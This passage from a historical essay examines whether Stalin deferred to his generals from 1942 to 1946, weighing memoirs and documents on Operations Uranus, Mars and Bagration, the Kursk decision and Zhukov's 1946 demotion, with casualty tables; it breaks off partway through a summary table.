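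Zhukov gained the most. Stalin made him deputy supreme commander in August, and the Manawatu Times, a New Zealand newspaper, reported the appointment on the 29th in *Zhukov Appointed Stalin's First Deputy* (1942). Zhukov also became an intermediary between Stalin and other generals. Moskalenko, an army commander whom Stalin removed that September, remembered waiting in a Kremlin anteroom while Zhukov spoke to Stalin. Zhukov then came out and told him his next post.

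### What the Party gave up, and what it kept

On 9 October the government abolished the commissars' share in command. According to the decree, the system "was based on mistrust of the military commands", which in the Civil War had included opponents of Soviet power. The decree stated that officers had since proved their loyalty, so the commissars were no longer needed. Commanders now had full authority over their units and full responsibility for them.

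The decree did not criticise the commissars. Even *The Front* had treated them kindly, with a commissar who calls the old general to account and secures the young one's promotion. Many commissars took command of units themselves, though Ziemke and Bauer suspect this was mainly because the army was short of officers. Others became deputy commanders for political affairs. They could no longer countermand a military order, but they could still report on their commander through a separate party channel.

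Although the Party was losing its veto over orders, political members kept their seats on the military councils of armies and fronts, and a commander could not lightly ignore a man such as Khrushchev. Party membership in the armed forces also grew, from 654,000 at the start of 1941 to 1.9 million at the start of 1943, slightly more than half of all party members.

Glantz considers the decree perhaps the clearest sign that Stalin trusted his officers politically as well as professionally. It is stronger evidence of trust than the government's earlier weakening of the commissars, which was reversed in the crisis of July 1941, because this time Stalin removed them while the Germans were fighting their way through Stalingrad.

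The Stavka also turned the army's experience into doctrine. Order No. 325 of 16 October required commanders to use tank and mechanised corps as whole formations instead of scattering them among the infantry, and to fight German tanks only where they had clear superiority. Stalin signed it, but Glantz describes it as a collection of lessons from earlier battles.

### How advice reached Stalin

The General Staff briefed Stalin two or three times a day. According to an unsigned article on Weapons and Warfare, he never made an important operational decision without consulting the relevant members of his command, above all the chief of the General Staff and, from August, Zhukov. Zhukov saw him in his Kremlin office more than 120 times during the war and spoke to him by telephone or telegraph on many other days.

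Front commanders often reported to Stalin through the staff. On the morning of 24 September, for example, Yeryomenko and Khrushchev spoke over the direct line from 5:25 to 8:45 with Bokov, a deputy chief of the General Staff, and dictated a long report for Stalin. In Eastern Front Docs' *Transcript of talk of deputy head of the Joint Staff* (2020), the two men list thirteen enemy infantry divisions operating around Stalingrad, two of them Romanian.

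After August Stalin regularly consulted Zhukov and Vasilevsky together on major decisions, instead of whichever members of the Stavka he chose. He also sent them out as Stavka representatives with wider powers than earlier ones, who had usually been attached to the headquarters of one front, as Mekhlis had been at Kerch. Zhukov and Vasilevsky coordinated several fronts at once and could give orders to their commanders. Vasilevsky was away so often that in December he had General Aleksei Antonov appointed as his deputy, and Antonov took over most of the daily work in Moscow.

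This arrangement gave Stalin two experienced observers whose careers did not depend on the reputation of any one front. They could check a commander's promises on the spot, which nobody had done effectively before Kharkov. Stalin also seems to have wanted commanders to check his representatives, since he punished the general in Rokossovsky's story for not complaining about one. But commanders who had seen colleagues shot had reason to fear speaking candidly.

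False reporting continued under the new routine. On 23 October Shcherbakov gave Stalin exaggerated figures for German losses, and Kudryashov shows that Soviet losses were understated. The official figures gave 23,363 Soviet soldiers taken prisoner since the invasion, when the real number was about four million. A direct check could catch a front that exaggerated its readiness for one operation, but it did not correct figures that the whole system had been distorting for more than a year.

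Zhukov wrote that Stalin did not object to sharp questions or argument, and that anyone who said otherwise was a liar. He also wrote that Stalin stopped being objective when he was angry, and that few men were brave enough to stand up to him then. Both remarks can be true if Stalin tolerated argument on most days. However, they come from a chapter Zhukov added to his memoirs in the early 1970s, when he wanted to defend the wartime command, including himself, against Khrushchev's charges.

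Ziemke and Bauer's description of Stalin as in "partial military eclipse" from September fits the planning of the counter-offensive better than the running of the war. Stalin still told his generals how to fight. On 5 October a Stavka directive demanded that the defenders of Stalingrad turn every house and street into a fortress and retake the parts of the city they had lost.

### Who thought of Uranus

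The Soviet counter-offensive at Stalingrad, Operation Uranus, struck far behind the city. In August Stalin had told Winston Churchill and the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would soon launch a great counter-offensive in two directions. Harriman later thought Stalin had meant Uranus, but Ziemke and Bauer believe the plan originated roughly a month later with Zhukov and Vasilevsky.

Zhukov says in his memoirs that on 12 September he and Vasilevsky were with Stalin, discussing how to dislodge the Germans from the Volga north of the city. The Soviet attacks there had been shallow, and each had failed against strong German defences. Stalin overheard the two generals telling each other that they needed some other solution, and he told them to work one out. They spent the next day at the General Staff and returned that night with a proposal to wear the Germans down in the city while the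 Soviets prepared a much larger attack. They then went to inspect the front, and at the end of September Stalin wrote "Approved" on their map.

Zhukov's dates need caution, since he misdated his meeting with Stalin in September 1941 and the Kremlin visitors' log does not support his account of January 1942. His story of the plan's origin is also suspiciously neat, with an overheard remark followed by a finished proposal a day later. The end of September is a more credible date. Morozov writes that historians generally consider it established that the General Staff drew up the plan in late September and early October from proposals by Zhukov and Vasilevsky, though he adds that its origin is still disputed and the main planning papers remain unpublished.

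Yeryomenko, who commanded the front in and south of the city, has a rival claim to the plan. Globe at War's *Sixth Army's Flanks Outside Stalingrad* (2018) accepts that he proposed a counter-offensive to the Stavka on 6 and 9 October, and that Rokossovsky and Khrushchev also pressed for a wider encirclement. It says that eight attacks on the flanks of the German army group had failed between July and early November, and that the front commanders wanted to strike further from the city, through the weaker Romanian armies. Glantz also calls Yeryomenko the principal architect of the operation. Osprey Publishing's *Stalingrad 1942–43 (3)* goes further, saying that Zhukov did not develop the idea, opposed it at first, and accepted it grudgingly only after Stalin had approved it.

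The historian Antony Beevor disagrees, saying in the interview *Tactics at Stalingrad* that the idea almost certainly came from Zhukov and Vasilevsky together. Osprey's version is possible, since Zhukov conducted the shallow attacks in September. But the publisher cites no document for Zhukov's opposition, and the attacks also served an urgent purpose by keeping German troops from the assault on the city.

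Yeryomenko's proposals are better evidence than a remembered conversation because they are dated and documented, but they do not prove that he was first. By 1 October the Western Front was issuing detailed orders for Operation Mars, an attack near Rzhev, so the high command was preparing large autumn offensives before he wrote. Ziemke and Bauer also say that the front commanders learned the secret of Uranus only in mid-October. If so, Yeryomenko may have proposed something close to a plan that Moscow already had. Vasilevsky had visited Yeryomenko's front in September, and either man could have given the other the idea.

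Politics affected who received credit for the Stalingrad plan. Yeryomenko published his recollections while Khrushchev ruled and Zhukov was in disgrace. Glantz praises them as precise and frank, which he attributes to looser censorship at the time, but Khrushchev had served beside Yeryomenko and would have liked a version that gave their front the credit. Zhukov's memoirs appeared after Khrushchev fell.

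The dispute affects what we can conclude about Stalin from the plan. According to an unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, he first suggested that Zhukov and Vasilevsky scale down their proposal, then accepted it in full. That would be deference, but it depends on the doubtful meeting. If Osprey is right, Stalin backed Yeryomenko against Zhukov, as he had backed Timoshenko against Shaposhnikov before Kharkov, and this time he chose well. *Soviets launch Operation Uranus*, which follows Zhukov's version, treats the operation as the first major sign that Stalin was ready to trust his generals. All of these accounts credit soldiers with the idea, but they also come largely from soldiers, and Stalin left no memoir.

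### Preparation and secrecy

The final plan targeted the long open flanks of Friedrich Paulus's German Sixth Army, which was fighting in and around Stalingrad. Romanian armies covered both flanks. Vatutin's new Southwestern Front, which shared only a name with the one lost at Kiev, would break through the Romanians on the Don north-west of the city, and Yeryomenko's troops would break through south of the city. The two groups would meet near Kalach on the Don, behind Paulus, while Rokossovsky's Don Front attacked between them to keep German divisions from escaping.

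Estimates of the Soviet forces differ:

| Source and scope | Men | Guns and mortars | Tanks | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morozov, three fronts, 1 November | 782,000 | 22,000 | 1,550 | 1,529 |
| *The Change Of Seasons*, Novaya Kalitva to Astrakhan, mid-November | 1,103,000 | 15,501 | 1,463 | 928 |
| Globe at War, three fronts, 18 November | over 1 million | 22,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Reinforcements arriving in November may explain much of the difference in men. The lower artillery figure probably leaves out light mortars. Soviet historians put the Axis forces at about a million, which would have made the two sides nearly equal. Ziemke and Bauer estimate just over half a million, including about 245,000 Romanians, which gives the Soviets a two-to-one advantage.

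Surprise mattered as much as numbers. If the Germans had taken Stalingrad quickly, or noticed the danger and stopped attacking, they could have pulled out enough troops to form a strong reserve. Zhukov and Vasilevsky therefore gave fronts and armies less time than usual to plan, and forbade the front commanders to begin their own planning before November. On 15 October the fronts received orders to go over to the defensive. Soldiers dug trenches around villages for German aircraft to photograph, and headquarters sent defensive orders by telephone in the hope that the Germans would listen in.

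The Fifth Tank Army, the spearhead of the northern attack, moved about 800 kilometres in three weeks and marched only at night. Field commanders usually made probing attacks before an offensive, and these tended to warn the enemy. Zhukov and Vasilevsky had considerable authority over the fronts but could not persuade the commanders to give up the practice, so they settled for limiting each probe to a battalion and having all the armies probe at the same time.

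The Soviet 62nd Army had to survive in the city until the counteroffensive was ready. By October the Germans had squeezed it into strips between 100 metres and 2.5 kilometres deep along the Volga, and its commander, Vasily Chuikov, had his headquarters 800 metres from the fighting. Hitler helped the Soviet plan by declaring on 6 October that capturing the whole city was the army group's most important task. According to the next chapter of the US Army history, Stalin had little to lose there and possibly much to gain. But he had to be patient and send the defenders only enough men to hold while the large reserves gathered elsewhere. The previous winter, by contrast, he had attacked nearly everywhere at once.

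Zhukov and Vasilevsky spent the first half of November visiting the three fronts with the heads of the artillery and the air force, briefing commanders down to division level. On 13 November they reported to Stalin that troops, fuel, ammunition and antifreeze were reaching Yeryomenko late and that the air support was not ready. They wanted to postpone the attack by a few days. Stalin raised no objection and sent them back to check again. Two days later he let Zhukov choose the date. In September 1941 the Stavka had pushed Yeryomenko into attacking Guderian before his troops were ready. This time the generals who would coordinate the attack decided when it could begin. Nothing suggests that Stalin had wanted to start at once, though, so he was delegating the decision rather than deferring to them.

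### The encirclement

Zhukov, after consulting Vasilevsky, set the start of the attack for 19 November on the Southwestern and Don Fronts and 20 November on the Stalingrad Front. He then left to direct Operation Mars, and Vasilevsky coordinated the attack. The Romanian defences gave way, and on 23 November the northern and southern Soviet groups met near Kalach. Morozov counts 22 Axis divisions and 330,000 men inside the ring, with a gap of more than 300 kilometres in the German front outside it.

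The plan deserves much of the credit, but German mistakes helped it succeed. Reinhard Gehlen, the head of German army intelligence on the eastern front, reported on 6 November that the main Soviet effort would come against Army Group Centre, far to the north. By early November, Paulus and Maximilian von Weichs, who commanded the army group at Stalingrad, expected an attack along the Don, but Osprey blames them for keeping too little armour in reserve. If the Germans had withdrawn from the city in October, the same plan would have trapped far fewer troops.

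Hitler refused to let the Sixth Army leave Stalingrad and ordered a relief attack. It began on 12 December and came within 35 to 40 kilometres of the pocket before Soviet troops stopped it. Meanwhile, a second Soviet offensive destroyed the Italian Eighth Army on the Don. The Soviet command had planned a larger version, Operation Saturn, to cut off the German armies in the Caucasus as well, but scaled it back and postponed that aim.

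Soviet planners had seriously underestimated how many men they had surrounded, and they needed ten weeks to defeat them. Voronov, the head of the artillery, planned and coordinated the final attack, which began on 10 January 1943. Paulus surrendered on 31 January, a day after Hitler had made him a field marshal, and the last German group gave up on 2 February. In those final weeks Soviet troops took 91,000 prisoners, including 24 generals. According to Osprey, nearly half of the prisoners died within six weeks, and only about 5,000 returned home.

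## From Operation Mars to Zhukov's demotion, November 1942 to June 1946

On 25 November 1942, two days after the Soviet ring closed at Stalingrad, Zhukov attacked the German Ninth Army around Rzhev, west of Moscow. Operation Mars came from the same planning sessions as Uranus, the Stalingrad counteroffensive, and it failed badly. Stalin was listening to the same generals in both cases, so any account that credits the victory at Stalingrad to his listening must also explain why Mars failed.

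### Operation Mars

The Germans at Rzhev held a bulge in the front about 150 kilometres across, left over from the previous winter's fighting. Zhukov saw it as the main threat to Moscow. According to Glantz's article *Counterpoint to Stalingrad* (Lost History), Zhukov argued in September that the Red Army should destroy the German Ninth Army there and then the rest of Army Group Centre, while others preferred to attack at Stalingrad. On 26 September Stalin ordered both attacks and put Zhukov in charge of the one at Rzhev, Operation Mars. Two weeks later the Stavka told the Western Front that it and the Kalinin Front were to encircle the Germans at Rzhev, take the town and free the railway from Moscow to Velikie Luki.

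Glantz counts 817,000 men and 2,352 tanks in the attack, against 23 German divisions. Konev's troops, attacking from the east, crossed the frozen river Vazuza but could not break out of their bridgehead. In the west, General Mikhail Solomatin's corps drove deep into the German lines south of Belyi. The Germans held Belyi, counter-attacked on 7 December and trapped about 40,000 men. Zhukov responded by attacking again on the Vazuza on 11 December, with almost 350 tanks on a sector four kilometres wide, and lost about 300 of them in two days. Solomatin destroyed his remaining heavy weapons and led the survivors out on foot on the night of 15 December. The operation ended on 20 December.

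Estimates of the Soviet losses vary widely, though three of the four figures come from the same historian:

| Total casualties | Of whom dead, captured or missing | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 215,674 | 70,374 | General Krivosheev, chief editor of the Russian statistical study of war losses |
| almost 250,000 | almost 100,000 | Glantz, lecture of 2001 |
| about 335,000 | about 100,000 | Glantz, book of 1999 |
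| nearly 500,000 | not given | Glantz, article on Lost History |

Glantz's lecture is later than his book and much closer to Krivosheev's count, so the book's figure of half a million is probably too high. Even on Krivosheev's figures, the two fronts lost more than 8,000 men a day, a higher rate than in the Stalingrad offensive. Glantz puts German losses at around 40,000.

### Diversion or main effort

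Zhukov and Vasilevsky both wrote afterwards that Mars was a diversion to keep German reserves away from Stalingrad. Glantz rejects this and, according to Houston's (1999) summary of his book on the battle, holds that Mars, not Uranus, was to be the main Soviet attack of the winter. Morozov gives him some support. The memoirs date preparations for Mars from mid-November, but papers published since show that they began in early October, no later than those for Uranus. On 1 November the two fronts facing Army Group Centre had 1.32 million men and 3,246 tanks, about 1.7 times the men and twice the tanks of the three fronts at Stalingrad. Morozov suggests that Uranus may have been the diversion, since it began first. That seems unlikely, because Zhukov had meant to start Mars on 28 October and only the late frost delayed it until after Uranus.

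An unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare makes the best case that Mars was a diversion for Uranus. It argues that the large forces west of Moscow were there to guard the capital, whatever the plan for the winter. Mars opened with thirteen fairly small attacks, whereas Uranus had a few very heavy ones. Pavel Sudoplatov, a senior officer in the Soviet secret police, says that its double agent Max, as the Germans called him, warned them of Mars on 4 November but did not mention Uranus. Sudoplatov also says that nobody told Zhukov about the leak, and the article concludes that only Stalin could have authorised it.

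Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhukov told one commander, Kuzma Galitsky, that his main task was to pin the Germans down, but Galitsky was attacking at Velikie Luki, on the edge of the operation, so we can learn little from the remark about the armies at Rzhev. Zhukov told Solomatin much the same thing after the breakout, when Zhukov had a defeat to explain. The order to encircle the Germans is also hard to reconcile with a plan merely to keep them busy.

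If Sudoplatov is right, both descriptions could be true. Zhukov could have been trying to destroy the Ninth Army while Stalin was content for him to fail, as long as the Germans stayed where they were. The attack did hold three panzer divisions that might otherwise have joined the attempt to relieve Stalingrad, which had only three of its own. But this would mean that Stalin let his deputy attack a forewarned enemy without telling him about the warning, which does not suggest growing trust.

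Stalin did not defer to Zhukov over Operation Mars, because the two men agreed. Glantz writes that Stalin accepted the proposal because he too was still angry at his earlier failures against Army Group Centre. The defeat did not damage Zhukov's career. Stalin promoted him to marshal on 18 January 1943, which the Weapons and Warfare article takes as a sign that Stalin did not think Mars had failed. But troops under Zhukov's supervision broke the land blockade of Leningrad that same day, so the promotion may not reflect Stalin's view of Mars.

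### Overreach in February and March 1943

The victory at Stalingrad encouraged Stalin and his generals to attempt far more. In early February the Stavka planned to defeat all three German army groups before the spring and to advance to the Dnieper and the borders of the Baltic republics. Between January and March eleven fronts attacked with more than 4.5 million men. Soviet troops took Kursk on 8 February and Kharkov on the 16th, and by the 18th they were close to the Dnieper at Zaporozhye, but they had outrun their supplies. The Stavka assumed that the Germans were about to abandon the Donbas and gave its armies objectives even further west.

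On 20 February Manstein struck the flank of the leading Soviet troops. Within days he had driven them back to the Donets, and by 18 March the Germans had retaken Kharkov and Belgorod. In the north Zhukov was directing Operation Polar Star, which was meant to encircle Army Group North and free Leningrad. It failed partly because the Germans left their exposed positions just before it began, and partly because the Stavka sent Zhukov's tank army south to stop Manstein.

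Glantz blames Soviet overconfidence and a misreading of intelligence for these defeats. Zhukov was overconfident too. According to another article on Lost History, he added Kursk to the list of objectives himself in late January. No one is known to have told Stalin he was attempting too much, so he and his commanders seem to have made the mistake together, as in January 1942. Their failure left a large bulge in the line around Kursk, with German armies to the north and south of it. It also reminded them all what German tanks could do to troops who had advanced too far.

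### The decision to wait at Kursk

In mid-March Stalin sent Zhukov to deal with the situation on the southern side of the bulge. On 8 April Zhukov wrote to him that the Germans would probably try to cut off Kursk with tank attacks from both sides. He advised against striking first. He thought it better to wear the Germans down against the Soviet defences, knock out their tanks, and then bring in fresh reserves for a general offensive. Zhukov printed this memorandum in his memoirs, but unlike the conversations there, it is a dated text from before the battle, and it proposes roughly what happened three months later.

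Stalin had reason to doubt the plan, since Soviet troops had failed to withstand the German offensives of the two previous summers. According to Weapons and Warfare, he asked Zhukov whether he was sure they could withstand another. He also consulted the two front commanders in the bulge. Rokossovsky, on the northern side, thought that the Germans could not attack before the second half of May and wanted three fronts to hit them first, provided he got more aircraft and anti-tank guns. Vatutin, on the southern side, expected the attack sooner and thought the Germans might turn north to get round Moscow, but he expressed no clear preference about whether to strike first.

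On the evening of 12 April Stalin met Zhukov, Vasilevsky and Antonov. They agreed that the Germans would most likely try to encircle the two fronts at Kursk, but did not rule out a later thrust towards Moscow. Shtemenko remembered that Stalin was especially uneasy about Moscow, but Stalin accepted Zhukov's plan and ordered the fronts to dig in. Behind them he placed a reserve to block a German breakthrough or lead the counter-offensive. It became the Steppe Front, with seven armies and eight tank or mechanised corps. Hitler signed the order for the attack, Operation Citadel, on 15 April.

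Before Kharkov in 1942, Stalin approved an attack that a front commander had proposed and the General Staff had advised against. In 1943 Rokossovsky also proposed an attack, but this time Stalin sided with the men who told him to wait.

It is less clear that Stalin was giving up a view of his own. Mikoyan, who ran much of the army's supply, wrote that Stalin sent for him on 27 March, twelve days before Zhukov's memorandum. Stalin told him that the Germans were massing around Kursk and ordered him to organise a strong reserve front for the critical moment of the battle and the counter-offensive after it. The date is reliable, because Mikoyan met the officer responsible for forming new units on 29 March, and by 1 April the head of the engineers was reporting on equipment for the new front. Mikoyan was recalling Stalin's words from memory, and a large reserve would also have been useful for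 a Soviet attack. But if he remembered them correctly, Stalin was thinking of letting the Germans attack first before he had Zhukov's advice in writing. Zhukov had been in touch with him since the middle of March, though, and may have given him the idea.

Stalin's worry about Moscow probably shaped the deployment. Zhukov and Vasilevsky later wrote that they had thought Vatutin's front, in the south, was in greater danger. Yet Rokossovsky, whose front was nearer the road to Moscow, had 738,000 men, and Vatutin had 534,000. On the sectors where the Soviets expected the main blows, Rokossovsky had 166 guns per mile and Vatutin had 94. Weapons and Warfare attributes most of the difference to fear for Moscow. If so, Stalin deferred to his generals on whether to wait for the German attack, but not on where the danger was greatest. Alternatively, the generals may have shared his fear at the time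 and forgotten it after the heaviest German attack came in the south.

### Three warnings and an argument for striking first

The Germans took much longer to attack at Kursk than anyone had expected. *Why Did the German Offensive on Kursk Not Take Place*, by Zamulin (2024), uses the war diary of Army Group South to reconstruct a conference in Munich on 4 May. Walter Model, who was to lead the northern attack, had warned Hitler that the Soviet defences in front of him were up to 20 kilometres deep and that he would need six days to get through them. Hitler feared the Soviet armies would escape from the bulge in that time and wanted to wait until June for more heavy tanks. Kurt Zeitzler, Halder's successor as army chief of staff, objected that the Soviets would gain more from a delay than the Germans. Günther von Kluge, who commanded Army Group Centre, also opposed the delay and said that some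 of the fortifications in Model's photographs were trenches from earlier battles. Hitler postponed the attack despite their objections.

The Soviet digging had therefore helped to delay the German attack, but Stalin could not see this from Moscow. *Order 0391 About the facts of sybstitution of educational work with repressions* (2023), a page of translated Soviet orders, includes the Stavka's warnings to the fronts. On 8 May, four days after the Munich conference, the Stavka told them to expect an attack on 10–12 May. On 20 May it warned of one between 19 and 26 May. Neither attack came. In its third warning, sent at 2:10 a.m. on 2 July, it correctly predicted an attack between 3 and 6 July.

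All three warnings told the fronts to keep their troops and aircraft ready to meet an attack, and the last two also ordered reconnaissance. None told them to attack first, so Stalin kept to the April decision in his written orders. The evidence that he was tempted to abandon it comes from the generals. Zhukov remembered that Stalin was unsure until about mid-May, because he feared that the defences would give way as they had in 1941 and 1942 but also doubted that his troops could beat the Germans by attacking.

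Vasilevsky wrote that the strain was greatest in June, when Vatutin became impatient and argued that they would miss their chance because summer was passing and the Germans were not coming. Vatutin wanted to attack by the first days of July at the latest. He took this to Stalin, who told Vasilevsky that the proposal deserved the most serious attention and ordered Vatutin to work it out in detail. Vasilevsky and Zhukov still wanted to wait. *Post-war disputes between Soviet commanders about the problems of planning* (Zamulin, 2025) examines the argument over Kursk that Soviet commanders continued in their memoirs. Vatutin had died of wounds in April 1944, so we have his case only as his opponents told it.

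Vatutin's argument against waiting had some merit. The Germans were receiving heavy tanks whose armour most Soviet tank guns could pierce only at close range, and mud would have hampered any autumn attack. But waiting helped the Soviets in most other ways. Between 1 April and 24 May the railways brought 2,640 trainloads of men and supplies to the Kursk area. Rokossovsky's front and the local people dug 5,000 kilometres of trenches and laid 400,000 mines. By July, according to Weapons and Warfare, the Soviets had more than twice as many men and three times as many guns as the Germans, much larger leads than in April.

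The Germans attacked on 5 July, before Stalin had decided on Vatutin's proposal. He had held to his advisers' plan for twelve weeks through two false alarms, although by their accounts he leaned at times towards attacking. This is the best-supported case of Stalin's deference in the war, but the deference was incomplete, because he might well have ordered Vatutin's attack if Hitler had postponed Citadel again.

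### The counter-offensives and their cost

In the north the Germans advanced only a few kilometres. In the south they came so close to breaking through that on 9 July Vasilevsky, there as Stavka representative, took two whole armies and parts of three others from the Steppe Front. Stalin had been saving that front for the counter-offensive. By 23 July the Germans in the south were back roughly where they had started.

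Zhukov writes that Stalin then wanted to attack towards Belgorod at once. By his account, Zhukov and Vasilevsky told Stalin that the troops first had to bring up fuel and ammunition, reconnoitre and regroup, and Stalin reluctantly agreed. The offensive began eleven days later, on 3 August, and Soviet troops took Kharkov for good on the 23rd. Zhukov is the main source for the argument, but the eleven-day gap is certain and needs an explanation of this kind. If his account is true, Stalin held a definite opinion and gave way, which makes this a clearer example of deference than the April meeting, though on a much smaller question.

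Stalin did not wait everywhere. On 12 July, with the fighting in the south still undecided, three fronts attacked the Germans around Orel, north of the bulge. On 17 July two other fronts attacked in the Donbas, but they had failed by the beginning of August. Glantz leaves open whether the Donbas attacks were meant to distract the Germans or to break their line. Their failure gives some idea of how Vatutin's offensive might have fared if he had launched it before the Germans had worn themselves out.

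The Russian statistical study of war losses gives these Soviet casualties for Kursk:

| Operation, 1943 | Total casualties | Of whom dead, captured or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of the bulge, 5–23 July | 177,847 | 70,330 |
| Orel offensive, 12 July–18 August | 429,890 | 112,529 |
| Belgorod–Kharkov offensive, 3–23 August | 255,566 | 71,611 |
| Total | 863,303 | 254,470 |

The Germans recorded about 54,000 casualties in their attack, so even from behind eight lines of defences the Red Army lost roughly three men for each German. But only the Soviet Union could replace its losses. Between 5 July and 23 August it sent in another 658,000 men and 3,300 tanks, while Germany sent in 55,000 men and about 200 tanks as reinforcements. By the end of September Soviet troops had reached the Dnieper on a broad front.

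Stalin and his generals then repeated some of the mistakes of the previous winter. Glantz describes two large autumn offensives that Soviet historians hardly mentioned. One, in Belorussia, lasted three months without reaching Minsk. The other was an attempt in October to take Kiev from bridgeheads over the Dnieper, including one at Bukrin, south of the city. It failed after three weeks. In November Vatutin's front attacked from the north instead and took the city. Waiting at Kursk had not made Stalin or his generals cautious overall. Glantz holds that until the summer of 1944 Stalin and his principal advisers believed in attacking along several main directions at once.

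### Rokossovsky's two blows

The best-known story of Stalin giving way to a general concerns Operation Bagration, the offensive that destroyed most of Army Group Centre in the summer of 1944. Rokossovsky, then commanding the 1st Belorussian Front, had to break through in swampy country near Bobruisk. He wanted to make two main attacks, one from the north-east and one from the south, because neither sector had room for all his troops.

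In his memoirs, Rokossovsky says that he presented his plan to attack from two directions in Moscow on 22 and 23 May. Stalin and his deputies insisted on a single main blow, as the textbooks recommended. Twice they sent him into the next room to think it over, and both times he came back with the same answer. Stalin then said that the front commander's persistence showed how carefully he had thought the operation through, and approved it. Rokossovsky's troops attacked in late June from both directions and trapped the Germans at Bobruisk within days.

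Zhukov, who coordinated the front during the operation, denied that any of this happened. He wrote that Stalin had approved both attacks on the basis of a General Staff draft on 20 May, before Rokossovsky came to Moscow. If that is true, Stalin and the General Staff already agreed with Rokossovsky and nobody gave way. Both versions explain why there were two attacks, so the attacks are not evidence for one version over the other.

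Neither marshal was a neutral witness. The story shows Rokossovsky being right when everyone else was wrong, and the deputies who opposed him presumably included Zhukov, which gave Zhukov a reason to object to it. The two men had also been rivals since November 1944, when Stalin gave Zhukov the 1st Belorussian Front as it was preparing to advance on Berlin. Zhukov's version names a date and a document that historians can look for, but he was careless or dishonest with dates elsewhere. Without a record from May 1944, the story should not count as established.

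If Rokossovsky's account is accurate, it is the clearest example of Stalin's deference in the war, since he would have stated his own view twice and then dropped it. But Rokossovsky's firmness was a poor reason to give way. Stalin had been misled before by confident commanders, including Timoshenko, who was just as firm before Kharkov, and Yeryomenko, who promised without hesitation to smash Guderian. Rokossovsky's plan was better because it suited the ground, which he knew and the men in Moscow did not.

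### Stalin takes back the fronts

Until the autumn of 1944 Zhukov and Vasilevsky spent much of their time in the field as Stavka representatives, coordinating Stalin's main offensives. Zhukov writes that Stalin then told him there were now fewer fronts on a shorter line and the Stavka could direct them from Moscow. In November Stalin gave Zhukov a single front, the 1st Belorussian, and moved its commander, Rokossovsky, to the 2nd. In February 1945 he sent Vasilevsky to command the 3rd Belorussian Front, whose commander had just died in action, and made Antonov chief of the General Staff. Stalin coordinated the advance on Berlin himself.

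Stalin and Antonov signed the orders for the Berlin operation, which are translated on the same page as the Kursk warnings. On 2 April Stalin told Zhukov to take Berlin and reach the Elbe within twelve to fifteen days. The order fixed the number of armies in the main attack and required at least 250 guns for each kilometre of the breakthrough. On 3 April he sent Konev similar instructions for the sector to the south. The boundary between the two marshals ended at Lübben, some 70 kilometres south-east of Berlin.

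Konev later wrote that Stalin had silently drawn the boundary between his front and Zhukov's on the map as far as Lübben, and that he took this as permission to compete with Zhukov for Berlin. The order confirms where the line ended but not why. Zhukov's troops then stalled on the Seelow Heights, east of the city, in frontal attacks that Glantz compares to Operation Mars. Stalin responded by letting Konev turn his tanks towards Berlin from the south.

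The explanation Stalin gave Zhukov was reasonable. In 1942 he had needed someone to coordinate fronts spread over enormous distances, but by 1945 the main ones stood side by side. He may also have wanted the credit for the last victory, and leaving the boundary open let him keep two ambitious marshals competing. He was taking back authority he had delegated rather than overriding his generals, since there is no sign that any of them objected to the new arrangement. He could do so with a few appointments because they had only ever held that authority for as long as he allowed it. He still relied on the General Staff to draft his orders.

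### The case against Zhukov

Zhukov ended the war as the most celebrated Soviet soldier. Fitzpatrick's *Who gets the dacha?* describes him as in effect the country's top military man from August 1942. In June 1945 Stalin had him take the salute on horseback at the victory parade in Red Square. Some people thought this surprisingly modest of Stalin, but his son Vasily later claimed that Stalin had fallen off a horse in rehearsal and did not want to risk riding in the parade.

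A year later Stalin turned on Zhukov. In the spring of 1946 the police arrested Aleksandr Novikov, the commander of the air force, and extracted a statement from him that accused Zhukov of boasting and of hostility towards Stalin. Novikov later said that his interrogators had written it and that he had signed it while exhausted. On 1 June Stalin put the charges to a meeting of the Higher Military Council, with the leading marshals present. On 9 June he signed an order removing Zhukov as commander of the ground forces and sending him to the Odessa military district, far from Moscow.

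In the order, Stalin accused Zhukov of losing all modesty and claiming credit for every major operation of the war, including some he had no part in. Stalin also accused him of gathering dismissed and discontented commanders around him. Kuromiya thinks Zhukov's popularity alarmed Stalin, who saw him as a possible political challenger.

The order is useful evidence because it gives Stalin's own account of who planned the war. He wrote that the State Defence Committee and the Stavka had discussed and adopted the plans for all important operations at joint meetings with the front commanders and senior members of the General Staff. This can hardly be accurate, since the full Stavka seldom met, but it allowed him to deny that any single general had been responsible for a victory. It also gave Stalin, who chaired both bodies, a share of the credit for every victory.

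Some of Stalin's charges were half true. He said that Zhukov had no part in planning or carrying out the destruction of the Germans at Stalingrad, because he was on another front at the time. Zhukov was away directing Mars when the encirclement began, but by Weapons and Warfare's count he had spent 43 of the previous 69 days in the Stalingrad area, and he had signed the map that Stalin approved. Stalin also reminded him that he had wanted to take Kiev from the Bukrin bridgehead, which the Stavka had judged unsuitable. He did not mention that Soviet armies had attacked from Bukrin for most of October 1943 before the Stavka came to that view. He acknowledged Zhukov's services at Berlin, but added that the city would not have fallen so soon without Konev and Rokossovsky.

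The order also affects how far to trust Zhukov's memoirs. He wrote them after Stalin had told the high command in writing that Zhukov's part in the war was smaller than he claimed, and after Khrushchev had disgraced him a second time. He had good reason to record each occasion when he had been right and Stalin had listened. Kursk is not among the operations for which Stalin denied him credit in 1946, which slightly supports the memoirs' account of that decision.

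According to Konev, several marshals told the meeting that Zhukov was difficult but not disloyal. Stalin did not have Zhukov arrested. The marshals may have changed his mind, or he may never have intended more than a demotion.

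## Explanations of the change

Any explanation of why Stalin changed has to fit the decisions that went badly after 1941 as well as the victories. The table lists the main decisions between Kiev and the advance after Kursk, with the advice Stalin received and what we know of his own view beforehand.

| Decision | Advice | Stalin's view beforehand | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiev, September 1941 | Budyonny: retreat to the Psel | Hold the city | Hold | The Germans destroyed four armies |
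| Winter offensive, January 1942 | Most front commanders: attack. Zhukov, by his own account: only in the centre | Attack everywhere | Attack everywhere | Some ground won, but no German army destroyed |
| Plans for spring 1942 | General Staff: defend and build reserves | Another general offensive | Defend near Moscow, attack in the south | Defeats at Kerch and Kharkov |
| Kharkov, spring 1942 | Timoshenko: attack. Shaposhnikov: too dangerous | Wanted an attack | Attack | The Germans counted 240,000 prisoners |
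| Uranus, autumn 1942 | Zhukov, Vasilevsky and Yeryomenko: encircle the Sixth Army | Unknown | Approve | 330,000 Axis troops trapped |
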